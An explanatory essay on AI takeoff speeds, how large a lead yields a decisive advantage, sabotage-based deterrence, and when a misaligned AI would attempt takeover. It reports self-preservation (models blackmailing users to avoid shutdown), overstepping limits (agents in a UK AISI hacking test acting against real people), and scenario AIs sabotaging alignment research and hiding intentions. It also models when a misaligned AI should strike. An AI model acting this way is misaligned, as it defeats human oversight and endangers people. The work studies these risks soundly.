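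Greenblatt argues that AI is unusually well suited to doing AI research. A company can give a model thousands of small research tasks, such as training a tiny model to a given standard as quickly as possible, and score the results automatically. Partial success is visible, which it often isn't in mathematics, and most improvements can be combined.

The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, pressed Greenblatt on what this would have meant in the past. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, with about 3 × 10²³ operations, and Greenblatt thinks Anthropic's much later Mythos took over a thousand times as many. To make the same progress in one year without new chips, researchers would have had to make up that whole difference with better algorithms. Patel also pointed out that many people were trying to build reasoning models in 2022, but these efforts succeeded only after computing power had grown.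 Greenblatt replied that plentiful computing power lets researchers get away with bugs and badly chosen settings, and that better researchers would need less of it because they would make fewer such mistakes.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. Erdil has long argued that AI research depends on computing power and experiments as well as ideas, so extra thinking soon stops helping unless computing power and experiments also grow. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance that within three years AIs would improve themselves by many orders of magnitude on a fixed pool of chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027. They agreed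 that either probability is high enough to require a serious plan.

Factories and robots would grow more slowly than AI capabilities. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats an industrial explosion, in which machines build more machines, separately from an intelligence explosion. *AI 2027* also puts the intelligence explosion first, with AIs becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027 and robots starting to build robots in 2028. In the worse of its two endings, the AIs wait until 2030 to kill nearly everyone because they first make sure they can survive without people.

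If a stock of robots doubles every year, the lead formula gives a side that starts three months earlier only 1.19 times as many robots, and going from a million to a billion takes ten years. Even if the stock doubled every month, a three-month lead would give that side only eight times as many. An AI could therefore be far ahead in software and barely ahead in machines. This limits how soon it could do without human industry, but it matters less if the AI can control factories and weapons that people have already built.

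### The evidence of late 2026

Most of this was extrapolation from weak data until November 5, 2026, when METR, a research organisation that measures what AIs can do, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on its staff, computing power and models, including unreleased ones, and interviewed about 15 employees.

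METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. If the old pace was tenfold a year, doubling the speed makes it a hundredfold a year, and a three-month lead grows from a factor of 1.8 to a factor of 3.2.

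The estimate is fragile. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the acceleration AI caused.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling is more impressive than it sounds. Capabilities grow through both training compute and better algorithms. If the two had contributed equally, and compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Researchers must also test their ideas, which takes computing power as well as labour. In Cotra's simple model,

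speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

so going two to three times as fast without extra experiment compute takes four to nine times as much labour. Since the easy discoveries also run out sooner, Cotra's rough figure for the present is ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12. Cotra compares this to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same by hiring any number of people.

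In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought assesses two conclusions that people drew from METR's findings. He finds strong evidence that AIs will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. He divides the feedback loop into three links: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. The first two links together correspond roughly to *m* in the AI Futures model, and the third to β.

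Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than it had seemed, and the other two slightly stronger. METR's findings count against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too. But a shortage of compute could still cap progress at several times today's pace, and Davidson calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". Even with such a cap, the gaps could be large. If progress ran at four times a pace of tenfold a year, a three-month lead would still be a tenfold lead.

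The AI Futures Project made a larger revision in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), calculating that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the group had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even in the most aggressive version of its model. It now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and its estimates of the chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

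Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extending the recent trend in research taste pointed to July or September 2027, and extending what staff say about their own productivity pointed to the middle of 2028. Keeping only the runs of the AI Futures model that matched METR's estimate gave February 2027, though also requiring them to match a smaller speed-up in May gave a later date. The methods are less independent than they look, because several rely on METR's estimate. The team hasn't settled why its model was so wrong, so the model's precise dates deserve less trust than the general direction of the change.

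Christiano's warning attracted attention because he had long been the best-known defender of gradual takeoff. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published on November 16, he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down, and put the risk of an AI takeover in that time closer to 10% than to 1%. Patel, who had been sceptical that AIs would rapidly improve themselves, came to expect superintelligence by 2030 and defended that forecast later that month in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

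Others shifted their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 possible but less likely than not, and suspects that some people are overreacting. When growth accelerates, a small error in the estimated rate of acceleration can move the expected date by years. Mowshowitz also notes that "timelines" can mean the time until a certain ability arrives, until it affects the physical world, or until the point of no return, after which humans cannot regain control.

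Most of these forecasts concern when takeoff will start, which affects the size of a lead only indirectly. The more relevant evidence is that growth has sped up and that AI itself seems to be part of the reason. If Davidson is right about the remaining uncertainty, progress could still settle at a few times its old rate, and AI could take years to get from human level to superintelligence.

### Whether smooth progress can suddenly change who would win

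One answer is that it can, because the chance of winning may change much faster than ability does. Let *r* be an AI's power divided by the combined power of everyone who would resist it. A simple formula for contests is

chance that the AI wins = *r*^*k* / (1 + *r*^*k*)

where *k* measures how much a small advantage counts. When *k* is 1, a side with twice the power wins two times in three. When *k* is 4, it wins 16 times in 17. The table shows how long the AI's chance of winning would take to rise from 10% to 90% if *r* grew steadily.

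| Growth of *r* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 6.3 years | 1.6 years |
| Tenfold every year | 1.9 years | 6 months |

In the fastest case, an AI that would probably lose a contest in January would probably win one in July, even though progress in this example is smooth throughout. The numbers are illustrative, and a real contest could be more or less decisive, but someone who expects smooth progress can still expect the balance of power to shift within months.

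The opposite answer is that *r* may hardly grow, because the people resisting an AI would also become more capable. Smooth progress means slightly weaker AIs always come first, and people can use them for defence. If defenders stay three months behind while effective compute grows tenfold a year, the AI they face will always have 1.8 times their effective compute, however capable both sides become. An AI might therefore be able to defeat the world of 2020 but not the world of its own time.

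This defence depends on how quickly people adopt new AI, and on the older AIs staying on their side. It also weakens if growth speeds up, even if no single model is much more capable than the last. When growth rises from one order of magnitude a year to 5.5, the same three-month delay turns a 1.8-fold disadvantage into a 24-fold one.

Secrecy can make that shift look more sudden than it is. In *AI 2027*, the leading company's internal AI is often at least a few months ahead of anything the public has seen. The company's researchers might see steady progress while a government that judges AI by publicly available products prepares for a much weaker opponent. Lifland thinks a closer race would probably narrow this gap, because companies would have less time to keep their best models to themselves.

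## What a decisive advantage is and how large a lead it takes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means a lead in technology and other things that is large enough to allow complete world domination. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) had already defined one possible result, a singleton, as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of the world it governs. A party could have a decisive strategic advantage and never use it, and countries could create a singleton peacefully by agreeing to a world government.

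Being ahead is not enough for a decisive advantage. A company may have the best AI in the world and no means of defeating even a small army. Being able to win a war comes closer, but a side that could win might still decline to fight because of what it would lose. Suppose that getting everything is worth 1 to the side that is ahead, that losing is worth 0, and that it already has *s* without fighting. If war would destroy a fraction *c* of the prize, attacking pays only when

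chance of winning × (1 − *c*) > *s*

A side that already has 60% of what it wants, and expects war to destroy 30% of the total, gains from fighting only if its chance of winning is above 86%. Victory is likely to be both total and quick only if the leader can win with losses and risks it will accept. Otherwise it has reason to bargain or wait, and others can use the time to catch up.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of advantage a state could have over its adversaries. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue them in most ways, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could defeat them completely despite their nuclear weapons, and only this would be a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense.

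### Thirty years' worth of progress

Fast takeoff is the easiest route to such a lead, but *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued that a slow takeoff might be enough. Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, but still gave at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would become able to take over the world.

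The argument starts from chess ratings, in which a 400-point advantage means winning about 90% of the time. Kokotajlo guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about that advantage over the entire world of 1910. According to the essay, there were several times in the past 300 years when the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If progress were 10 times faster, a three-year lead would be worth as much as those 30 years, and if it were 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would be.

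How large a lead in power the 400 points represent also depends on the kind of contest. In the previous section's contest formula, a 90% chance of winning takes about nine times the opponents' combined power when *k* is 1, but only 1.7 times when *k* is 4. Nobody knows which value would fit a war against an AI, so historical ratings can only suggest how large a lead would be enough.

People who doubt that any project could get so far ahead often cite Christiano. As Kokotajlo summarises their case, sudden jumps in technology are rare, and one project is very unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. Trade and theft spread new ideas, so rivals are never far behind, and they can form coalitions against the leader.

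Kokotajlo replied that a project doesn't have to make more discoveries than the rest of the world combined. If ten projects keep their discoveries secret, and the leader makes 12 a month while the others make 10 each, the leader pulls further ahead of every rival each month, although it makes only 12 of the 102 discoveries. A project might also keep its secrets long enough to matter. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, and still needed four more years to build its own. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but secrets are harder to keep across a whole economy than within a single company.

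In this example, a coalition could undo the leader's advantage by pooling its discoveries. Kokotajlo expected such coalitions to be harder to run than trade embargoes, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later withdrew a central step of the argument. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart will still be three seconds apart at full speed, even though the distance between them, like a lead in ideas, has grown. If most of the leader's progress comes from public research, which also moves the followers forward, the lead in time shrinks. Keeping a three-year lead while the whole field speeds up tenfold is therefore almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead in the twentieth century.

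How much of the argument holds depends on how much research the leader keeps secret. Suppose the field used to produce 10 important ideas a year, so a 30-year lead meant 300 ideas, and the leader starts three years, or 30 ideas, ahead. The table shows how long the lead would take to reach 300 ideas if rivals receive every public idea but have no secrets of their own.

| Share of the leader's new ideas that stay secret | Progress 10 times faster | Progress 100 times faster |
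|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 years | 2.7 years |
| 30% | 9 years | 11 months |

Rivals would have many years to steal ideas or unite at 10 times the old pace, but might have less than one year at 100 times. Rivals with secrets of their own would slow the leader down in every case. Kokotajlo still thinks a single company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year takeoff.

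Christiano's position was closer to this than Kokotajlo had assumed. The review quotes Christiano agreeing that a major power could pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. His doubts were about smaller organisations, such as companies. Kokotajlo answered that a company would not need to fight the US government if it could gain control of it through lobbying, activism and some trickery. In the version Kokotajlo usually imagined, AIs that the company had built or bought would already control the company by then.

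A reader of the review proposed, as an upper limit on the lead required, that an AI controlling more than half of the world's economic output could probably win by ordinary military force, without new technology or exceptional persuasive skill. Under the contest formula, however, an AI with half of the world's power has only an even chance of winning. For a 90% chance, it would need 90% of the total when *k* is 1 and about 63% when *k* is 4. Most arguments for a quick takeover assume that superior planning or technology would let an AI win with a much smaller share.

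### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, yet it did not use them to dominate the world. This looks like a case of a large lead that did not produce total victory, and its implications for AI depend on why the United States held back.

One explanation is that the United States could not have won, or not reliably. It had at most a few dozen bombs in the first two years and limited means of delivering them, while the Soviet army was strong enough to overrun much of Western Europe in response. If so, the United States was ahead without having a decisive advantage. Its four-year lead was also short by Kokotajlo's standard of 30 years, and technology was not advancing 10 times faster to make up the difference.

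A second explanation is that winning would have required too much sacrifice. Americans had just fought a world war and wanted their soldiers home, and a defeated Soviet Union would have been an enormous territory to occupy. The United States was already the richest country in the world and fairly secure. In the inequality above, *s* and *c* were both high, so even a good chance of winning might not have justified a war.

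Others point to moral and political restraint. American leaders would have had to kill millions of people without provocation and defend the decision to voters and allies. Not everyone felt this restraint, however. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. American officials may also have felt less urgency because many expected the monopoly to last longer than it did.

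If the United States held back because it was too weak or had too much to lose, the case suggests that a side can have a frightening weapon and still be far from able to dominate the world. A misaligned AI would face some of the same obstacles, since it too might have few weapons and might lose a great deal by damaging the industry it relied on. If the United States held back out of conscience, the case offers little reassurance, because an AI with alien goals might have no such scruples. More than one of these reasons could have applied, and the American decision alone can't show how much each mattered. But the small American arsenal and the Soviet army would have made world conquest doubtful even for a government without such scruples.

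### Mexico and Peru

The Spanish conquests are the standard example on the other side. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 Spaniards, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, surrendered two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor, Atahualpa. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest in passing that a country with the only superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs.

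Many historians would object that the conquistadors were not that overwhelming. Matthew Restall points out in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that Spaniards made up less than 1% of the attackers in the siege. Most of the others were Nahuas, like the Aztecs themselves, and many had been Aztec subjects. The city-state of Tlaxcala, which had resisted the Aztec empire for decades, contributed tens of thousands of experienced warriors, along with food and a safe place to retreat to. According to *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the Tlaxcalans did not expect the direct rule that Spain went on to impose, because a dominant city in their region usually taxed its subjects and left their politics and religion alone.

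Disease and internal division also helped the Spanish. Smallpox killed many of Tenochtitlan's defenders, though it also struck Cortés's local allies. In Peru it arrived before Pizarro and killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir. Two of the emperor's other sons then fought a civil war for the throne, and Pizarro captured the winner. By 1535 the Spanish side had more than 3,000 Spaniards and about 150,000 local allies.

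It is hard to say how much disease contributed to the conquest. If an epidemic cut a defender's strength by 90%, a force outnumbered a thousand to one would still be outnumbered a hundred to one, so something else must account for its victory. But a society that loses most of its people may also lose its commanders, its harvest and its ability to coordinate, which could reduce its strength by far more than 90%.

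The historian Camilla Townsend, in *Burying the White Gods* (2003), gives more weight to technology. Local archers could shoot six times as fast as a Spanish gunner, but their arrows rarely got through metal armour, and on open ground the Spaniards were nearly invincible. Ships mattered even more. Seven ships brought men and supplies in mid-1520, and three more arrived early in 1521. Townsend accepts that without allies the Spaniards would have starved or been crushed by greater numbers, but argues that their technology kept the allies loyal. Cortés burned more than ten Tlaxcalan villages before Tlaxcala made peace. When the Aztecs captured dozens of Spaniards during the siege, many allies went home, and in Cortés's account they returned after news that another ship had brought powder and crossbows.

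Restall and Townsend disagree more about emphasis than about what happened. Tlaxcala had fought the Aztecs for decades without destroying their empire, so the Spaniards must have added something important, but they could not have taken the Aztec capital alone. The conquests are therefore good evidence that a small force with better technology can decide a war in a divided society, but poor evidence that it could defeat a united one.

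The role of allies is only partly reassuring, because humanity is divided and an AI might offer some governments or companies help against their rivals, as Cortés did. Those allies could discover too late that they had misjudged the AI. But the conquistadors also had a secure base across an ocean, which the Aztecs could not reach. An AI that ran on human-controlled computers and needed human workers to keep the power on would begin without such a base.

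The conquests were also slow. Restall notes that campaigns in and around the former Aztec empire continued for 26 years after Tenochtitlan fell, and the last independent Inca state survived until 1572. Spain eventually controlled both regions, so these cases fit the prediction of a total victory better than the prediction of a quick one.

Famous victories are also a biased sample, since few people remember the small forces that lost. Origins' *The Fall of Tenochtitlan* describes one such loss in the Philippines. When Chinese rebels rose against the Spanish in Manila in 1603, Luis Pérez Dasmariñas assured the men under his command that "25 soldiers are enough for all of China". He then led them against a larger Chinese force, which killed him. Anyone who estimates the required lead from Cortés and Pizarro alone, without counting such failures, will set it too low.

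### Striking before the lead matures

Rivals who expect a competitor to gain a decisive advantage have a reason to act before it does. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues based a theory of deterrence on this incentive. They named it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

A country racing to build superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the AI. If it loses control, every other country is in danger, and if it keeps control, it might use the AI to dominate them. Its rivals therefore have a motive to disable the project before it succeeds. A country that expects this may decide not to start. Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists by default and that governments mainly need to recognise it.

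Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation that rises from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI. A large project would be hard to protect. Building a data centre underground takes three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it before it was finished. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend agreed warnings, inspections, and data centres far from cities. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades, but they hope it would delay superintelligence and prevent anyone from gaining a monopoly.

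Pre-emption would weaken the case for a quick, total victory by a state, because rivals could end a lead before it becomes decisive. But several conditions have to hold.

Rivals must recognise the right moment to act. A nuclear test is easy to notice, but a model can become much more capable without any visible change to the building that houses it. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* lists this as one of the first limits of the nuclear analogy, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that Hendrycks and colleagues underestimate how hard such progress is to detect. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could only roughly estimate how much faster the company's models were improving, and a foreign intelligence service would usually have less information.

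Projects might also become easier to hide. In his critique *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that training now takes place in huge, obvious data centres and that developers make little effort to conceal it. A government willing to sacrifice some efficiency could conceal its training. Inspections would help only if a country that agreed to them had no secret second project, and the rewards for cheating would be immense.

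Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that deterrence works only if each side is confident that its rival takes superintelligence seriously, that the rival would attack, and that the attack would either work or lead to total war. Countries have often failed to act in clearer cases. North Korea, for example, built nuclear weapons after betting correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop it. Superintelligence has no agreed threshold, so leaders would be tempted to believe that the danger had not yet arrived.

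Even a successful attack might delay a project by only months, and Mowshowitz doubts that this would be worth much. The value of a delay depends on takeoff speed. A three-month setback would erase a three-month lead, which could be a very large lead in a fast takeoff. But the rival would then be at the front too, and the other side would have a reason to retaliate. Without an agreement to stop, each could keep sabotaging the other.

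A limited attack could also start a war. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* explains that an escalation ladder gives the target chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether mild measures are enough. But MIRI singles out the top of the ladder, where the attacker threatens assets outside the project. The aim then shifts from stopping the project, as in an attack on a data centre, to punishing the government behind it, which could be much harder to keep under control. Mowshowitz thinks missile strikes on many data centres would probably lead to full-scale war, perhaps a nuclear one.

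*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could turn this impulse into stable deterrence. This is a reasonable case for preparing, but it does not show that a rival government would believe the threat in time, and one that doubted it might keep racing.

### When the contender is an AI

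Deterrence works on whoever decides whether to take the risk, so the threat of sabotage can influence a government that is building a superintelligence, including one that would never seize power itself but might lose control of what it built. The fear of an uncontrolled AI may even make the threat easier to accept, since the country that lost control would be in as much danger as its rivals and might welcome their help.

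A misaligned AI inside a project would benefit if its developers and their rivals both believed it was safe and unremarkable. Rivals would have to detect the AI's intentions as well as its capabilities, and even its own developers might not know either. If governments relied on AI to analyse intelligence about foreign projects, that analysis could also be unreliable.

Once an AI had escaped, most of the ladder would be little use. Sabotage works best against one large, known facility, but Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an escaped AI copying itself to scattered data centres and stealing money to fund further plans. People could still attack the computers it used, but the more copies there were, the more they would harm themselves by doing so. Threats to punish it would be weaker still, because it would have no cities or citizens to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that if a single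 powerful system got loose, people might never regain control.

People still have some leverage over an AI that needs particular chips, power stations or factories, because destroying them would impair it wherever its copies were. This leverage is greatest while software is far ahead of robotics, and it declines as machines become able to maintain themselves. It also works only if people are willing to damage systems that they depend on too.

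## Whether a misaligned AI would wait until it was sure to win

Controlling chips and factories doesn't protect people against an AI that obeys them until it no longer needs them. If AIs wait that long, people would see either no takeover attempt or a complete defeat. If AIs act while they can still lose, people will probably see failed attempts first, and perhaps limited successes, such as an AI gaining control of one company.

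A failed bid for control leaves people in charge, and they can then inspect other AIs, tighten security or stop building more capable systems. An AI that might lose also has a reason to settle for a small, safe gain or a bargain, which an AI certain of winning has much less reason to offer. Either outcome would fall between people keeping control and the AI taking it completely.

### A model of waiting

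A simple model illustrates the trade-off. Suppose a misaligned AI's chance of winning, *p*(*t*), rises the longer it prepares. Meanwhile it faces a constant risk, at a rate of *h* a month, that people will replace it or find it out. (Here *h* is not the share of control that people hold, and *k* below is not the decisiveness of a contest.) The chance that it lasts *t* months is e^(−*ht*), so if it plans to move at time *t*, its overall chance of winning is

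*p*(*t*) × e^(−*ht*)

The AI's overall chance of winning is highest if it acts when *p*′/*p* = *h*, where *p* is its chance of winning if it acts at that moment, *p*′ is the rate at which *p* is rising, and *h* is the risk, per unit of time, of losing everything while it waits. The AI should keep waiting as long as *p*′/*p* is greater than *h*.

Suppose also that preparation has diminishing returns, so that *p*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−*kt*), with a larger *k* for an AI that prepares faster. Then *p*′ = *k*(1 − *p*), and the AI moves when

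*p* = *k* / (*k* + *h*)

The table uses *k* = 0.5 a month. Its last three columns show how the story ends.

| *h* (per month) | Months before it moves | *p* when it moves | People stop it first | It tries and fails | It tries and wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 9.2 | 0.99 | 4.5% | 1% | 94.5% |
| 0.05 | 4.8 | 0.91 | 21% | 7% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.50 | 50% | 25% | 25% |

When *h* is 0.05, an open bid is ten times as likely to succeed as to fail, so people would probably get no practice at defeating one. When *h* is 0.5, half of all bids fail, but the AI still moves after six weeks because waiting would be worse for it.

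In the model, failure and replacement are both worth nothing to the AI. If replacement were worth something, the AI would have more reason to wait. For example, if its successor would share some of its goals and deliver half of what it wants, the AI in the bottom row would wait until *p* reached 0.75 instead of 0.5.

The model also assumes that the AI judges *p* correctly. Suppose *h* is 0.05 and the AI believes that *k* is 0.5 when it is really 0.1. It will move after 4.8 months, expecting a 91% chance of success, but its real chance will be 38%. With many AIs, the ones that overrate themselves will tend to move first, so the earliest attempts may be much weaker than those the average AI could make later.

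Poor prospects don't deter this AI, because it has nothing to lose by failing. Multiplying *p* by a constant leaves *p*′/*p* unchanged, so even if its chance of winning could never rise above 10%, it would still attack once that chance reached about 9%.

### Rivals as a reason to hurry

The blogger titotal reached a similar result in *AGI Battle Royale*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay assumes for the sake of argument that advanced AIs are single-minded maximisers, which titotal doubts. Under that assumption, an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and one that wants to turn it into pencils are enemies of each other and of humanity, so every new AI is another rival.

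Even an update to the same program could be a rival. If the old version wants blue paperclips and the new one wants red, the old version gets nothing when the new one wins. If the old version knows an update is coming, it has to escape, sabotage the update or give up.

In titotal's model, an AI's overall chance of winning is its chance of beating humanity, *P*, divided by the number of equally strong AIs, *N*, that would then fight over the prize. Growth in *N* corresponds to *h*. If *P* starts at 1% and doubles every year while *N* grows by 50%, the AI should wait until *P* stops rising. If *N* triples every year instead, the AI's overall chance falls from 1% to about 0.67% after one year, so it should attack at once.

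The starting value of *P* makes no difference to this choice, so the AIs that improve most slowly are the quickest to attack. The result would be a series of doomed attempts. Rivalry also favours fast plans over reliable ones, since a plan with a 50% chance of beating humanity can be better than one that is certain to work but takes longer and lets more rivals appear.

An AI might instead try to delay the arrival of rivals. In titotal's example, it gets another AI to carry out an attack that kills hundreds or thousands of people, so that the public becomes wary of building more AIs. With the numbers titotal chose, this raises the AI's eventual chance of winning from 1% to 2% if the plan takes three years, but doesn't help if it takes six. Either way, people would have noticed the attack, and titotal considers it extremely unlikely that life would go on as normal during a slow takeover.

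The argument depends on *N* growing faster than *P*. titotal expects this, partly because taking over the world seems very hard, but accepts that most people who work on AI safety probably disagree. If each advanced AI requires an enormous facility, rivals will appear slowly. The argument also assumes that the AIs' goals rule out sharing. Like the waiting model, it assumes that all an AI loses in a failed attack is its chance to attack later.

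### When a bid is worth the risk

Carlsmith's *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* sets out the conditions under which an AI would have reason to seek power. The AI must be able to make plans, stick to them and consider ones that involve defying people. It must also care about the consequences of its actions over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. For example, an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help.

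Behaving well for years makes sense as a strategy only for an AI with long-term goals. An AI that cares only about this week's task has no reason to wait longer than that, so if it breaks the rules at all, it will do so this week.

An AI that meets these conditions still needs an incentive. Carlsmith compares its best plan for seizing power with its best alternative, using four quantities:

- **Satisfaction** is how good the alternative is for the AI.
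- **Ambition** is how much it values the power it would gain.
- **Inhibition** is how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way.
- **Failure aversion** is how much it dislikes trying and failing.

One rough way to combine them is that a bid is worth making when

*p* × (ambition − inhibition) − (1 − *p*) × failure aversion > satisfaction

Carlsmith's example is an employee who has an even chance of stealing $10 million from her company and getting away with it, though she would have to spend her life on the run. She may refuse because she likes her job (satisfaction), thinks stealing is wrong (inhibition) or fears prison (failure aversion). If her ambition is 1, satisfaction 0.6, inhibition 0.1 and failure aversion 0.3, she needs a chance of success above 75%.

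In the waiting model, every quantity except ambition is zero, so the AI attacks however bad the odds are. An AI that was fairly content with its work would not gamble on a 1% chance of winning. One that expected people to replace it next month still might, because its satisfaction would be low.

If an AI could take over easily, most of these considerations would stop mattering. Failure would be too unlikely to worry about, and with many routes to power, the AI could probably find one that its inhibitions didn't rule out. Even a slight preference for ruling the world over its best alternative would then be enough for it to try. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments about AI risk focused on this case and neglected the harder calculation an AI faces when it might lose.

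Making AIs more content, or more afraid of failure, is therefore better at preventing early takeover attempts, which people could defeat, than later ones, which they couldn't. These measures still help, because an AI that waits longer gives people more time to discover that it is misaligned or to build a safer replacement. But they also make any attempt that does occur more likely to succeed.

Carlsmith also distinguishes local from global vulnerability. For instance, an AI might be able to manipulate its own training without any prospect of escaping, let alone taking over the world. An AI that acts only when it is sure to succeed could therefore take many small steps instead of waiting for one big strike, and never make a risky bid for power.

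### Losing control in 2027 and noticing in 2030

The "race" ending of *AI 2027* consists largely of such steps. By September 2027 the leading company's newest system, Agent-4, is working against its developers. It stays where it is, holds back the alignment research that might expose it, and plans to give its successor, Agent-5, goals that serve Agent-4. People find signs of sabotage, and an employee leaks them to the press. But the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind, so a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

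By December, Agent-5 is advising senior officials. It could perhaps stage a coup, but people might still switch it off. So it keeps gathering influence and breaks rules only when it is extremely sure nobody will catch it. The scenario describes December as probably the last month in which people have a plausible chance of controlling their future.

The next two years seem to go very well. The economy booms, most diseases are cured, and many people who had worried about AI say they were wrong. Most people learn that the AIs are misaligned only in 2030, when the AIs turn on them.

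Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Lifland why such a capable AI would wait so long. Lifland answered that it would lose very little by waiting. The main danger would be people taking back control, and by then the AI would know this was very unlikely. Meanwhile it could build enough factories and power plants to be sure of surviving without people. Some argue that an AI would hurry because the expansion of the universe puts a few more galaxies out of reach every year, but Lifland considers that loss too small to matter.

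In terms of the waiting model, *h* has fallen almost to zero, so even a tiny improvement in *p* is worth a delay. Lifland admitted it is a little odd that the AI is confident people won't stop it but not yet confident it can manage without them. The team had no strong view on the exact date. If the AI needed less industry, or felt less secure, it would act sooner.

Lifland also explained why Agent-4 doesn't escape. Outside the company it would have few chips and might be overtaken by the AIs that stayed behind. Spreading to more computers would also make it easier to notice. Inside, it can hope to guide the company's decisions and then the government's. He thought Agent-4 would have the best reason to escape if it couldn't pass its goals on to the next model, because then it would lose either way.

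*AI 2027* and titotal differ most on whether an AI's successor is a threat to it. In titotal's view, the successor is an enemy, so waiting is dangerous. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 designs its own successor, so it loses almost nothing by being replaced. An AI that expects a hostile successor has reason to act early and visibly, while one that designs its successor can wait for years. Which pattern people see may therefore depend on whether developers can keep their current models from influencing the goals of the next ones.

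The scenario also puts one company clearly ahead. Lifland now expects a closer race, in which other companies' AIs could help watch for rogue ones. That would make escape harder, though he thought escape might still be the best option for a misaligned AI that trustworthy rivals were about to expose.

### What current systems do

Some tests suggest that AIs will act early when people threaten to replace them. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe 2025 experiments in which models from several companies worked against their users, in some cases blackmailing one to avoid being shut down. These invented scenarios show what a model may do when someone presents it with such a choice, but not that it would plan for that moment on its own.

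In July 2026, AI agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. UK AISI had set the agents a difficult hacking challenge on a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

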